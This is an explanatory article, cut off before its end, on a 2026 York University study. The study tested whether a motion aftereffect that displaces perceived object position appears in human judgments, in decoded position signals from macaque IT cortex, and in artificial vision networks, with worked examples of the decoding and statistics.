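# A motion illusion tested on people, monkeys and AI vision networks: the 2026 York University study

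## What did the study ask, and what does a reader need to know first?

The motion aftereffect is a visual illusion. After someone has watched steady motion for a while, a still object seems to drift the opposite way, or to sit slightly to that side of its true position. In 2026 a team at York University in Toronto reported that position signals in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys (IT cortex, a late stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway) shift in the same direction as people's judgments, even though the image on the screen doesn't move. Artificial vision networks showed almost no shift in comparable tests.

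People place the same object only about a third of a degree of visual angle further right after leftward motion than after rightward motion, which is less than the width of the full moon (about half a degree). The illusion is useful because it separates an object's pixel position, where it actually is in the image, from its perceived position, where an observer reports it to be. These almost always match. In *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) set out to find which of the two positions IT cortex represents.

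Ordinary pictures can't show whether IT neurons track where an object is or where it appears to be, because the two positions are the same. Other researchers had already worked out objects' positions from the activity of IT neurons with fair accuracy, but they used pictures of this kind, so their method would have succeeded whichever position the neurons tracked. IT also receives its input, through several stages, from areas that form a map of the retina. A trace of that map could remain in IT and explain the earlier results, even if it has nothing to do with what the animal perceives.

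With the aftereffect, an experimenter can show one picture twice at exactly the same pixels and change only the motion that came before it. If IT holds pixel position, the position read from its neurons should come out the same both times. If IT holds perceived position, the readout should move against the direction of the motion. (A shift would not reveal which brain area produced it. IT might receive a signal that earlier areas had already displaced, and Yakubovskaya and colleagues list that among the possible mechanisms.)

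### Authors, versions and coverage

Elizaveta Yakubovskaya, Hamidreza Ramezanpour, Matteo Dunnhofer (who also works at the University of Udine in Italy) and Kohitij Kar, the senior author, posted the study as a preprint on 11 March 2026. The journal *Current Biology* published it later that year. All the study's figures quoted here come from the preprint, and the journal version may differ in places.

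Press coverage followed on 2 October. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) called current models "rigid and pixel-bound". "Blind spot" is an odd name for the result, since people misplaced the object while the position read from the networks stayed with it.

The work had been under way for at least two years when the 2026 preprint appeared. *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT*, a May 2024 conference poster by Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, reported that a video-recognition network called SlowFast showed a bias like the monkeys'. In the preprint, SlowFast shows almost none. This change affects how far readers can rely on the network result.

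### From the retina to IT cortex

Signals from the retina reach the cortex in an area called V1, at the back of the head. From there, a route called the ventral stream runs forward through V2 and V4 to IT, in the temporal lobe.

Each visual neuron responds to only part of the scene, its receptive field. In V1 the fields are tiny and the neurons respond to short edges at particular angles. According to *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, V4 contains neurons that respond to the curvature of an object's boundary, and neurons in IT combine information over larger areas and respond to more complex shapes. Traditionally, this progression is explained as the brain giving up information about where an object is in order to identify it. A neuron that responds to a face anywhere in a large part of the scene is useful for recognising faces, but its response alone is a poor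 guide to where the face is. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* includes position among the "nuisance parameters" that IT's representation of objects tolerates.

A neuron that tolerates changes in an object's position can still carry information about that position, though. It can respond more to faces than to chairs at every location and still fire somewhat harder when the face is on the left. One such neuron provides little information about location, but a hundred with different, overlapping fields can together indicate it quite well. Earlier recordings had even found position easier to read from IT than from earlier areas on the route.

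The middle temporal area, or MT, specializes in motion and lies outside the ventral stream. Its neurons respond to particular directions of movement, and their responses weaken when that movement goes on for long. Researchers have mostly traced the motion aftereffect to this weakening. An illusion that begins in MT could also affect IT, because MT projects strongly to V4, and V4 feeds IT. V4 also has patches of neurons that respond to particular directions of motion. Yakubovskaya and colleagues cite evidence that IT neurons respond to drifting stripes and moving dots, and that monkeys get worse at telling motions apart when experimenters disrupt IT.

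All this is hard to reconcile with the best-known account of how the brain handles vision, the two-stream hypothesis. In the version Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed in 1982, the ventral stream handles *what* an object is, and the dorsal stream, which runs up into the parietal lobe, handles *where* it is. The hypothesis had good evidence behind it. *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective* recounts that by the late 19th century researchers had found that monkeys with parietal damage struggled to locate objects, while those with temporal damage struggled to tell objects apart. Anatomical studies later found largely separate connections leading to the two lobes.

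Melvyn Goodale and David Milner revised this division in 1992, proposing that the ventral stream serves perception and the dorsal stream serves action, such as reaching and grasping. Under their account, IT could represent position, which a strict what/where split gives no particular reason to expect. If IT does represent position, it would most naturally be *perceived* position.

Later findings have made both versions less clear-cut. According to *Two Visual Pathways in Primates Based on Sampling of Space*, the dorsal stream takes part in recognising objects that are novel, unconventional or otherwise hard to recognise. Ventral areas, in turn, carry information about an object's size, rotation and position. *Recovering stimulus locations using populations of eye-position modulated neurons* describes both streams as representing shape and space, though often in significantly different forms.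 So by 2026 it was no surprise that IT contains information about position, but nobody had shown what kind of position it was.

### Artificial networks as models of IT

An artificial vision network takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and processes it through a series of layers. In the first layer, each unit multiplies the numbers from a small patch of the picture by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after replacing negative sums with zero. Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it. This design, called a convolutional network, is the most common one in the study. A picture's features at a given layer are the outputs of all the units in that layer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, using a very large set of photographs but no brain data, until the network performs some task well, typically naming the object in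 the photograph.

It was therefore striking that such networks could predict brain activity. To test this, researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and a network. They fit a weighted sum of the network's features to each neuron's responses to some of the pictures, then check how well the sum predicts that neuron's responses to the rest. *STSBench* credits Yamins and colleagues with finding that networks trained to recognise objects predict IT activity well. Later work found that the order of the layers also matches the order of the areas, with early layers predicting V1 and later ones V4 and IT. The approach has since become routine, and *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* applied it to 162 models at once.

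A high score for matching the ventral stream is weak evidence of which task shaped that pathway in the brain. In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained networks to estimate a few spatial properties, such as an object's position and pose. These networks matched the ventral stream about as well as networks trained on hundreds of object categories.

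Kar's laboratory raised a different doubt in the same month as the motion study. It reversed the prediction, using the activity of neurons to predict network features. The test used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object and 300 more in altered styles such as outlines and drawings. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' features less well. The team found no such asymmetry between one monkey's neurons and another's. The networks apparently contain many features that have no counterpart in the recorded brain activity.

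Such scores come from still pictures, each considered separately. The aftereffect is a harder test because it depends on what the viewer saw before the picture, and because a network passes only if it makes the same error as a person.

Yakubovskaya and colleagues used nine networks that other laboratories had trained for engineering purposes. Seven are static networks, which process each image without information from earlier ones. They include AlexNet, from 2012, several of the widely used ResNets, and one transformer, a design that divides a picture into patches and combines information across all of them. The other two, SlowFast and ConvRNN, are temporal networks, which combine information across successive frames or time steps. For each network, the team took features from the layer that best matches monkey IT on Brain-Score, a public benchmark for such comparisons. The preprint gives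 the size of the position shift for seven of the nine networks. None of the nine is one of the large general-purpose models that the public now uses.

### How a decoder reads position

The researchers cannot read an object's position directly from IT cortex, so they need a decoder, a linear formula that turns the activity of many neurons, or many network units, into a position.

Suppose there are only three units. Unit A fires more the further right an object is, at 10 + 2*x* spikes for an object *x* degrees right of centre. Unit B does the reverse, at 10 − 2*x*. Unit C fires for dogs wherever they are. A decoder for horizontal position is then

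estimated position = 0.25 × A − 0.25 × B + 0 × C

When an object is one degree right of centre, A = 12 and B = 8, and the formula gives 1. Unit C gets a weight of zero because it carries no information about position. Including it doesn't affect the estimate, so a single population of neurons can carry information about both what an object is and where it is.

Now leave the object alone and let the units' activity change, as it might after a spell of motion:

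| What happens to the units | A | B | Decoded position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 8 | 1° right |
| Both lose 2 spikes | 10 | 6 | 1° right |
| Only A loses 2 spikes | 10 | 8 | 0.5° right |

If all units lose activity equally, the decoded position stays the same, but an unequal loss moves it half a degree to the left even though the object hasn't moved. So whether a general drop in activity shifts the decoded position depends on how much each unit loses.

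With real data nobody knows the weights in advance, and a computer has to find them from examples. Yakubovskaya and colleagues used ridge regression for this. It picks the weights *w* that make the following total as small as possible:

sum over images of (estimated position − pixel position)² + α × (sum of all *w*²)

The first part penalises wrong answers and the second penalises large weights, with the number α setting the balance between them. The second part is needed because there are far more units than pictures. The transformer supplies 50,176 features per picture, while each decoder had only 30 pictures to fit. Infinitely many formulas can therefore reproduce the 30 positions perfectly, and most of them fail on a new picture. The team had 40 pictures for the motion experiment, so they fitted each decoder on 30 and tested it on the other 10. They rotated the groups until every picture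 had been used for testing, then repeated the whole procedure until they had run it 100 times with different groupings.

For the monkeys, the inputs were counts of spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared. With no motion beforehand and more than 150 recording sites, decoded and pixel positions correlated at about 0.60 horizontally and 0.68 vertically (1 would be perfect). Some of the networks did better, with ResNet-18 reaching 0.81 and 0.85, so a lack of position information would not explain a network's failure to show the illusion. A good correlation means that a simple weighted sum can recover position from the activity, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the monkey's brain computes anything like that sum.

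The decoder was fitted to predict pixel position. This does little to bias it towards one of the two answers, because pixel position and perceived position nearly coincide without motion beforehand, so a decoder fitted to one also fits the other. The team then applied the same weights to responses to the same pictures after an adapter, the moving striped pattern that brings on the illusion. Because the picture and the decoder are both fixed, any change in the decoded position, called the position shift, must come from a change in the activity itself. The left-right difference is the horizontal position after a leftward adapter minus the position after a rightward one, in degrees, and is positive when the illusion is present. The same subtraction works on people's mouse clicks, monkey neurons and network features, so all three can be compared directly.

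## Why do people see a still object in the wrong place after watching motion?

In 1834 a writer named Addams described staring at a waterfall for a few seconds and then looking at the rocks beside it, which seemed to slide upwards. The illusion is still commonly called the "waterfall effect", and many descriptions mention only this false movement. The York experiments depend on a second effect, in which a still object also appears in the wrong place. Researchers discovered it in the late 1990s, during an argument about objects that really do move.

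Snowden (1998), in *Shifts in perceived position following adaptation to visual motion*, found that after people had watched motion, a still pattern seemed to drift and its perceived position changed. Romi Nijhawan had earlier reported that a moving object looks as if it is ahead of a still one flashed right beside it, and suggested that the brain predicts the moving object's position to make up for its own delays. That effect might instead occur because the flash takes longer to reach awareness, and the moving object has travelled on by then. Such a delay can't explain Snowden's result, because a still pattern is in the same place however long the brain takes to register it.

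Nishida and Johnston reported a similar result in *Nature* the following year. Watanabe et al. (2010) describe the test object in both studies as a still windmill pattern. Nishida and Johnston also suggested that illusory motion might shift an object's apparent position, as real motion can. For example, when a texture moves inside a stationary window, the window looks displaced in the direction of the movement.

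This can't be the whole explanation, because the false movement and the false position don't always occur together, and they fade at different rates. In *Motion adaptation distorts perceived visual position*, McGraw, Whitaker and colleagues (2002) changed the contrast and fineness of the pattern between adapter and test. Such changes greatly weaken the false movement, but the position shift remained. This helps explain why the York team could use stripes as the adapter and pictures of bears and cars as the test.

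Turi and Burr (2012), in *Spatiotopic perceptual maps in humans*, tested most directly whether the position shift comes from the drift people see in a still object. Seven observers watched two patches of stripes, one above the other, drift in opposite directions at 3° per second. After a minute of this, and six more seconds before each trial, they judged which of two test patches was further right. The test patches were either still, so they seemed to drift, or moving at the speed that made them look still to that observer. Cancelling the apparent drift roughly halved the position shift. The shift was also smaller when still patches appeared for only 50 milliseconds, too briefly to give much sense of movement. Part of the shift therefore seems to come from the visible drift, as Nishida and Johnston proposed, and part from something else.

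Turi and Burr also had observers move their eyes 12° between adapter and test. The illusory drift appeared only when the test fell on the same part of the retina as the adapter, which fits what Addams saw on the rocks. The part of the position shift that didn't need visible drift was tied to the adapter's location on the screen instead. Other researchers dispute this second finding, and *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* calls it controversial. The York result doesn't depend on it, since its participants kept looking at the same spot.

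### The York experiment on people

Yakubovskaya and colleagues recruited 79 people aged 18 to 45 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Of these, 22 saw stripes drifting right, 22 saw stripes drifting left and 35 saw no stripes. Everyone judged the same 40 greyscale pictures. Each showed one of eight objects, such as a bear, a car or a face, on an unrelated natural background.

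People in the two adapted groups looked at a white cross while the stripes drifted for 30 seconds. Each trial then showed them three more seconds of stripes, a picture for a tenth of a second, and a blank screen on which they clicked where the centre of the object had been. The extra three seconds were needed because the illusion wears off fast. In *Relative Visual Oscillation Can Facilitate Visually Induced Self-Motion Perception*, 30 seconds of moving patterns produced aftereffects that lasted about two seconds on average. The picture's duration was closer to that of Turi and Burr's 50-millisecond patches than their half-second ones, so much of the York shift may be possible without the object seeming to drift. The data can't confirm this because the team asked people only where the object was, not whether it seemed to move.

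The table gives the average shifts. Negative horizontal numbers mean left, and positive vertical numbers mean down.

| | Horizontal shift | In pixels of a 256-pixel image | Vertical shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| After rightward motion | −0.20° | −3.2 | +0.03° |
| After leftward motion | +0.13° | +2.1 | −0.01° |
| Left-right difference | +0.33° | +5.3 | −0.04° |

Both horizontal shifts were opposite to the stripes' motion, and chance would rarely produce shifts this large (p < 0.001 after rightward motion and p = 0.004 after leftward). The vertical shifts were indistinguishable from zero, as expected after purely horizontal motion. Adaptation didn't make people's answers much noisier. When the team split each group at random and compared the two halves' average answers, horizontal positions correlated at 0.96 with no adapter, 0.93 after rightward motion and 0.96 after leftward.

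The left-right difference varies less from picture to picture than either shift measured from the unadapted group, with a standard deviation of 0.23° compared with 0.32° and 0.26°. This is probably because subtracting one adapted group from the other leaves out the unadapted group's random errors. The subtraction also removes any effect that watching half a minute of stripes has regardless of their direction. If the differences follow a bell curve, about nine in ten pictures showed a difference in the expected direction.

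To get from pixels to degrees, Yakubovskaya and colleagues used the formula

degrees = (*p* − *s*/2) × (16/*s*)

where *p* is the position in pixels and *s* is the width of the image in pixels. Subtracting *s*/2 puts zero at the centre, and 16/*s* treats the whole image as 16° wide. With 256 pixels, each pixel is 0.0625°, so 0.33° comes to about 5.3 pixels, or 2% of the image's width.

Elsewhere, however, the preprint describes the pictures as filling the central 8° of vision. If that means 8° from edge to edge, every figure in degrees should be halved, and people's left-right difference would be about 0.17°. The comparison with monkeys and networks would still hold, because the team put all the positions on the same scale. The figures in pixels would not change either.

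For the online participants, measurements in degrees are nominal because people at home could sit at any distance from the screen. An image 16 centimetres wide covers 16° from 57 centimetres away and nearly 23° from 40 centimetres. The team rescaled everyone's clicks to a common image size, which corrects for different screen resolutions but not for different viewing distances.

A more serious weakness is that different people saw the two directions of motion. People have small habitual biases in where they place things. Turi and Burr found such biases in their observers, and tested each person with both directions so that the biases would cancel. In the York experiment the biases can't cancel, because the difference between the two groups' responses includes any difference in their biases. The statistical tests don't correct for this. They treat the 40 pictures as the sample and test whether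 the shift is consistent across pictures, which it would also be if one group tended to click further left.

How much this matters depends on how widely people's habitual biases vary. If those biases had a standard deviation of 0.3°, the chance difference between the averages of two groups of 22 would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 × √(2/22), or 0.09°, so a gap of 0.33° would be very unlikely. If the biases had a standard deviation of 1°, chance could easily produce such a gap.

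The team also reports no eye tracking for the online participants. Eyes tend to follow drifting stripes, and if someone's gaze slipped to the right of the cross without their noticing, they would judge the next object to be too far left. Eye movements could therefore cause the same error as the illusion. Turi and Burr didn't record eye movements during their main experiment either, but they had checked each observer's in a training session.

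Despite these limitations, the human effect is probably real. Several laboratories had already found it, and the York team knew beforehand which way the shift should go. It went that way in both adapted groups, and only along the axis of the motion. The exact size of the effect is less certain, and repeating the experiment with the same people in both conditions would measure it more precisely.

### From tired neurons to false motion

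The usual explanation of the aftereffect assumes that the brain judges direction by comparing neurons, such as those in MT, that prefer opposite directions.

Suppose a still picture draws 10 spikes from the neurons that respond to rightward motion and 10 from those that respond to leftward motion. The two counts are equal, so the picture looks still. Then stripes drift right for 30 seconds. The rightward neurons fire strongly at first but gradually respond less, a decline called suppression. The leftward neurons have had little to respond to, so their response hasn't weakened. When the still picture returns, it draws 8 spikes from the rightward neurons and 10 from the leftward ones. The leftward neurons now lead by two spikes, as they would if something were moving slowly to the left.

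These numbers are made up, but Winawer, Huk and Boroditsky (2008) note that the drop in activity is the generally accepted cause of the false motion. The drop explains why the false motion runs opposite to the real motion, and why it fades as the neurons recover. It also explains why the rocks seemed to move when Addams looked at them. The suppressed neurons cover one part of the retina, and he had turned that part towards the rocks.

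The shift in perceived position is harder to explain this way. If suppression affected only neurons that respond to the adapted spot, the illusion should occur only there. But according to *Centrifugal propagation of motion adaptation effects across visual space*, adapting close to the point of gaze also distorts perceived position further out, beyond where the motion was. The account is also incomplete because an imbalance between neurons that respond to rightward and leftward motion amounts to a false velocity, and a further step is needed to turn that into a false position.

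### Position as something the brain tracks

One candidate for that step is a tracking method from engineering. A GPS receiver, for example, keeps a running estimate of its position, moves that estimate along at its estimated speed, and corrects it as new, noisy signals arrive. In *Unifying account of visual motion and position perception*, Kwon, Tadin and Knill (2015) proposed that human vision works in much the same way, with a single tracking process producing both the position and the motion that people see.

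Their model starts from how objects move:

position now = position a moment ago + elapsed time × object's velocity

texture motion at the eye = object's velocity + texture's own velocity

Motion at the eye is ambiguous. A football in flight travels and spins at once, and the movement of the markings on its surface combines the two. The brain has to work out how much of that movement belongs to the ball as a whole, using noisy information about the ball's position, its velocity and the motion of its markings. The ball's travel and spin both persist from one moment to the next, with a tendency to slow down and some random change.

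The best way to combine such signals, if the noise is as the model describes it, is a procedure called a Kalman filter. Cut down to position alone, it repeats two steps:

prediction = last estimate + elapsed time × estimated velocity

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (position signal − prediction)

*K* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how closely the estimate follows the position signal. When the signal is blurred, *K* is smaller and the estimate relies more on the prediction, and therefore on the velocity.

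As an illustration, take a still object at 0° and give the tracker a false velocity of −2° per second, as if a rightward adapter had just ended. Over 0.1 seconds, the length of the York test image, the false velocity alone moves the estimate by −2 × 0.1 = −0.2°. This happens to match the shift people showed after rightward motion, but only because the example uses a convenient velocity. The position signal normally pulls the estimate back, by an amount that depends on *K*. With an update every hundredth of a second, the results are:

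| *K* | Error after 0.1 seconds | Error if the picture stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (position signal ignored) | −0.20° | keeps growing |
| 0.05 | −0.15° | settles at −0.38° |
| 0.1 | −0.12° | settles at −0.18° |
| 0.5 | −0.02° | settles at −0.02° |

The error levels off when the push from the false velocity at each step eventually equals the pull from the position signal. The tracker then holds a steady position for the object while still estimating that it is moving. This is physically impossible, but people in experiments by Kwon and colleagues reported something close to it.

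Ten people took part in those experiments. In the first, noise patterns moved at 10° per second inside stationary circles, and the circles looked displaced in the direction of the movement. The displacement grew when the edges were blurred and when the circles were further from the point of gaze. The model predicts this because position is harder to see under those conditions. It also predicts that the texture will seem to move more slowly when the displacement is larger, because the tracker attributes more of the texture's motion to the object. All the subjects showed that relationship strongly.

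Kwon and colleagues then used the numbers they had fitted to that experiment to predict the results of others. In one, a disc moved straight down while its texture moved sideways, and people saw the disc veer to the side. After about a quarter of a second, its perceived sideways position stopped changing, but people still saw it moving at a slant, as the model predicts. In another test, the texture's direction turned steadily inside a stationary circle, and the circle seemed to travel round a loop, slightly ahead of the texture. The tracking model produced that lead with no extra adjustable numbers. Simply adding the texture's motion to the object's can't produce it, even with three. Because the model predicted these new results without refitting, they are good evidence that human vision does something like tracking.

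However, all of these experiments used real motion, and all the displacements were in the direction of that motion. Kwon and colleagues didn't test the aftereffect. To extend the model to it, we have to assume that suppressed neurons give the tracker a false velocity signal, and that the tracker uses it like any other velocity signal. This assumption predicts the correct direction of the shift and explains why a still picture can appear in the wrong place.

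The tracker may not fully explain the size of the shift. For one of Turi and Burr's observers, the stripes had to move at 0.8° per second to look still. A false velocity of that size would shift the estimate by at most 0.08° in a tenth of a second, or 0.16° between the two directions, which is about half of what the York team measured. The comparison is loose because the two laboratories used different stripes and tests. Part of the shift also remained when Turi and Burr's patches looked still. If the motion signals had cancelled out, the tracker would have had no velocity to use, and the patches should have appeared in their true positions. Either some motion signal affects perceived position without producing visible movement, or adaptation also changes the position signal.

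The York data could help test whether tracking causes the shift. If it does, objects far from the point of gaze should appear to shift more than objects near it, because their position signals are weaker. The 40 pictures have objects at many distances from the centre, so the comparison would need no new experiment.

### Is the error good for anything?

According to Neuroscience News, neuroscientists increasingly regard such mistakes as "signatures of optimal, energy-efficient biological computations". Yakubovskaya and colleagues write more cautiously that the biases may be signs of the brain reconciling fast-changing input with a stable view of the world. The alternative explanation is that neurons get tired and people see things wrongly until the neurons recover.

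There is a decent case that adaptation is useful. Half a minute of identical stripes provides little new information, and spikes use energy, so a neuron that responds less to the stripes saves energy and keeps more of its range free for whatever comes next. Yakubovskaya and colleagues cite recordings in which adaptation made it easier to tell from IT activity what a new picture showed, provided the picture differed from the adapter. Similar aftereffects occur for colour and texture. *Visual aftereffects and sensory nonlinearities from a single statistical framework* treats them all as the result of surroundings that have put the visual system into a particular operating regime. One general principle could explain all these illusions, but so could fatigue, since there is no reason to expect it only in neurons that respond to motion.

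Letting motion influence perceived position also has a plausible use. A ball at 10 metres per second covers a metre in a tenth of a second, so an observer who saw it only where it had been would reach for the wrong place. Johnston and Hu (2024), in *Motion-induced spatial shifts and motion-based contrast enhancement are linked*, suggest that the process that makes moving patterns look less blurred than they should may be related to the one that shifts them forwards. Both benefits depend on real motion. After watching an adapter, the observer sees an object that is still, so shifting its estimated position makes the estimate less accurate.

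The word "optimal" is misleading here because a Kalman filter gives the best estimate only if the errors in its signals average out to zero. After adaptation, the velocity signal is wrong in the same direction every time. A tracker that took account of the suppression would subtract the false velocity and put the object where it is. People still misplace the object, which suggests that later stages of vision don't fully make this correction. The position shift is better described as the result of applying a sensible rule to a biased signal, and nothing in the tracking account implies that the shift itself is useful.

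To show a benefit, researchers would have to find a task that people do better after adaptation, such as noticing small changes in the speed of the stripes, and then show that the improvement can't happen without the misplacement. The York experiment on people didn't include such a task or measure energy use, and people's position judgments were no more consistent after adaptation than before it. Turi and Burr, who found the distortion in all their observers, wrote that its function was "far from clear", and the York results haven't changed that. The fatigue view isn't established either. The error is only two or three pixels, follows half a minute of unusually monotonous viewing and fades within seconds, so even a modest benefit from adaptation could outweigh it.

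## Does the position signal in the monkey brain shift too?

In 2016, ten years before the York study, Hong and colleagues showed that an object's position could be read from IT cortex. They used recordings from monkeys that looked at 64 objects, each set against an unrelated photograph at a random position, size and angle. A linear formula estimated the object's position better from IT activity than from V4 activity, even though V4 is closer to the retina and has a finer map of the scene. To find an object's centre, the brain has to know which edges belong to the object, and V4 neurons probably respond nearly as much to the background's edges. According to *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex following object*, the accuracy of the readings from IT also correlated with the accuracy of people's judgments, which suggests that the brain may use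 this signal.

IT neurons can signal an object's position even though many have very large receptive fields. Op de Beeck and Vogels measured fields from 2.8° to 26° in the front part of IT. Most of these neurons had a single most sensitive spot, and their responses declined smoothly with distance from it, so even a small movement of the object changes the response. DiCarlo and Maunsell (2003) found that position affected responses much more than the size of the fields would suggest. They used shapes only 0.6° wide and kept them within 1.5° of the point of gaze, and the median neuron still responded about 60% less at some positions than at others.

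Large fields needn't make the population less accurate either. Suppose every field doubles in width. Each neuron's response then changes half as steeply as the object moves, which cuts the information it provides to a quarter, because information depends on the square of that slope. But each field also covers four times the area, so four times as many neurons respond to the object. These effects cancel if the fields are spread evenly and the neurons' random errors are independent. Real IT fields cluster towards the point of gaze, so accuracy probably falls off further out. Still, the brain scans of people in *Position Information Encoded by Population Activity in Hierarchical Visual Areas* fit the general idea. Activity in late visual areas predicted an object's position about as well as activity in early ones, especially horizontally.

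Position information also seems to be well organised in IT. In *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, Lindsey and Issa measured how separately an object's position and identity affect neural activity. The separation was greater in IT than in V4, which should make it easier to extract one with a simple formula, regardless of the other. The position signal also depends on experience, since in the object-training study mentioned above, trained monkeys' IT activity held about a fifth more information about vertical position than untrained monkeys' did. This hints that the signal has a use, because a passive leftover from the retina's map would not obviously improve with training. However, all these experiments used ordinary pictures, so they can't show whether IT represents pixel position or perceived position.

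Yakubovskaya and colleagues first repeated the 2016 result. Their correlations were about 0.60 horizontally and 0.68 vertically, close to the earlier 0.63 and 0.66. They are good enough for the experiment but not high. Horizontal positions in the 40 test pictures have a standard deviation of about 1.3°, so with a correlation of 0.60 the decoder's typical error on one picture is still about 1°. An illusion of less than a degree is therefore detectable only by averaging over many pictures.

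### The recordings

The team recorded from two adult male rhesus macaques. Each had two or three electrode arrays in IT cortex, each a 4-millimetre square with 96 electrodes. Most of the data are multiunit activity, so each site's count combines the spikes of several neurons near the electrode's tip. For the position analysis, the team kept only sites that responded fairly consistently to repeats of the same picture, and pooled them regardless of their location in IT.

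The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a small white square in the centre of the screen, and they received water for doing so. On each adaptation trial, stripes drifted left or right for three seconds. After a brief blank, one of the 40 pictures appeared for a tenth of a second. The team measured IT activity from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the picture came on. Earlier studies had found that IT activity in this window predicts what people and monkeys recognise.

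The monkeys watched the stripes for only three seconds per trial, compared with the 30 seconds people watched before their first trial, but the monkeys' adaptation could build up from trial to trial. The stripes drifted the same way on every trial of a recording session, with only a second between trials, so the monkeys spent about two-thirds of the session watching that motion. This probably strengthened the illusion, but the drawback is that no session included both directions.

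Average activity in IT declined while the stripes drifted, and in one example unit the fitted curve drops by about 40% in the first second. The team also compared each site's responses to the 40 pictures before and after adaptation. Some sites' responses barely changed, while others changed a great deal, and a site's sensitivity to one direction did not always match its sensitivity to the other. A position shift requires this kind of unevenness, as in the three-unit example.

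### The same decoder, before and after

The team fitted its decoder to responses recorded without stripes, then applied the same weights to responses recorded after adaptation. They tested each version of the decoder only on pictures it had not been trained on. A new decoder fitted after adaptation would have learned to correct for the illusion, because it would have been trained to match the changed activity to the unchanged pixel positions.

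With the weights fixed, the arithmetic is short:

position shift = sum over sites of (site's weight × change in site's response)

The team standardised the responses across sites beforehand, so a general drop in activity should have had little effect.

The table gives the average results, with people's results for comparison. Positive numbers mean right or down. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard deviations, treating the 40 pictures as the sample.

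| | Monkey IT | 95% range | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal, after rightward motion | −0.71° | −0.97° to −0.45° | −0.20° |
| Horizontal, after leftward motion | +0.14° | −0.13° to +0.41° | +0.13° |
| Left-right difference | +0.84° | +0.57° to +1.11° | +0.33° |
| Vertical, after rightward motion | +0.16° | −0.14° to +0.46° | +0.03° |
| Vertical, after leftward motion | −0.06° | −0.39° to +0.28° | −0.01° |

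After rightward motion, the decoded positions moved left by an amount that chance variation between pictures would almost never produce (p < 0.001). After leftward motion they moved right, as the illusion predicts, but too little to be statistically significant (p = 0.33). This second result is consistent with both no shift and a shift as large as people's. The vertical changes were not significant in either case.

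So the claim that IT shifts in *both* directions rests mostly on the left-right difference. The monkeys' two shifts are unequal in a way that the illusion alone doesn't explain. We can split them into a shift of about 0.28° to the left, whichever way the stripes moved, and a shift of about 0.42° against the direction of motion. Based on the published standard deviations, the constant leftward shift is about two and a half standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be an accident of which pictures the team chose. It might reflect some general effect of watching stripes, or a change in the recordings between the sessions with stripes and those without. Subtracting one adapted condition from the other removes it in either case, which is a good reason to use the left-right difference.

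The subtraction also rules out a simple kind of fatigue, because rightward and leftward stripes stimulate the same parts of the retina with the same edges. Neurons that respond to position and edges but not to direction should tire equally under both, so their fatigue should cancel out. If the adapters caused the difference, some signal about the direction of motion must have affected the activity in IT.

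The monkeys' left-right difference is about two and a half times as large as people's. There is little reason to expect the sizes to match, because the decoder is the experimenters' own formula and the rest of the monkey's brain may weight the same neurons quite differently. Adaptation moved the average decoded position and also rearranged the positions of individual pictures. People's average horizontal answers for the 40 pictures before and after adaptation correlated at 0.92 or higher. The correlation in IT was much lower, close to the 0.69 that the team later obtained from networks with artificially weakened units. Yakubovskaya and colleagues suggest that areas after IT transform the signal further before it affects behaviour.

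### How much the whole pattern changed

The team also asked whether adaptation changes how IT represents the pictures in relation to one another. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that compares two tables of similarities.

To make one table, take each site's responses to the 40 pictures and subtract that site's average. Then, for any two pictures, multiply their responses at each site and add up the products. The sum is large when the two pictures produce similar patterns of activity. Doing this for every pair gives a 40-by-40 table, *K*, for responses without stripes, and a second table, *L*, for responses after them. In its simplest form,

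CKA = sum of (*K* × *L*) / √(sum of *K*² × sum of *L*²)

where each sum runs over all the entries in the tables. The result is 1 if the tables are identical apart from an overall scale, and close to 0 if they have almost nothing in common.

Neural responses vary from trial to trial, so CKA would fall short of 1 even if adaptation had no effect. The team estimated a ceiling by randomly splitting each condition's trials in half, comparing the halves, and correcting for the smaller number of trials in each. After rightward motion, CKA was 0.36 against a ceiling of 0.56 (64%). After leftward motion, it was 0.32 against a ceiling of 0.37 (86%). The team describes both as markedly reduced, but that description fits only the rightward result.

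Leftward motion therefore had the weaker effect on both measures. Noisy recordings might explain some of this, since two halves of the same data agreed rather poorly (a ceiling of 0.37). But noise can't easily explain all of it, because the *decoded positions* were more consistent between halves of the data after leftward motion (0.77 horizontally) than after rightward motion (0.67). Perhaps the recorded sites were less sensitive to leftward motion. Testing more animals, with arrays in slightly different places, would show whether the imbalance is common in IT or specific to these two monkeys.

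The drop in CKA is limited support for the illusion because CKA can miss a change that shifts the decoded position. In the earlier three-unit example, unit A lost two spikes and the decoded position moved half a degree to the left. If A loses two spikes for *every* picture, its average also falls by two. Subtracting the average then removes the loss, so CKA stays at 1 even though every object is decoded half a degree too far left. Adaptation could also scramble the similarities between pictures, and so lower CKA, without moving the average decoded position. The CKA result is therefore evidence that rightward motion in particular changed how IT represents the pictures, but the evidence for a shift in position comes from the decoder.

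### Sessions, pictures and animals

A fixed decoder converts any change in the recordings into a change of position, whatever its cause. Electrodes can move slightly in the brain from day to day and may then pick up somewhat different neurons. Because each session used only one direction of motion, such a change between sessions would contribute to the left-right difference. About half the time, it would push that difference in the direction the illusion predicts.

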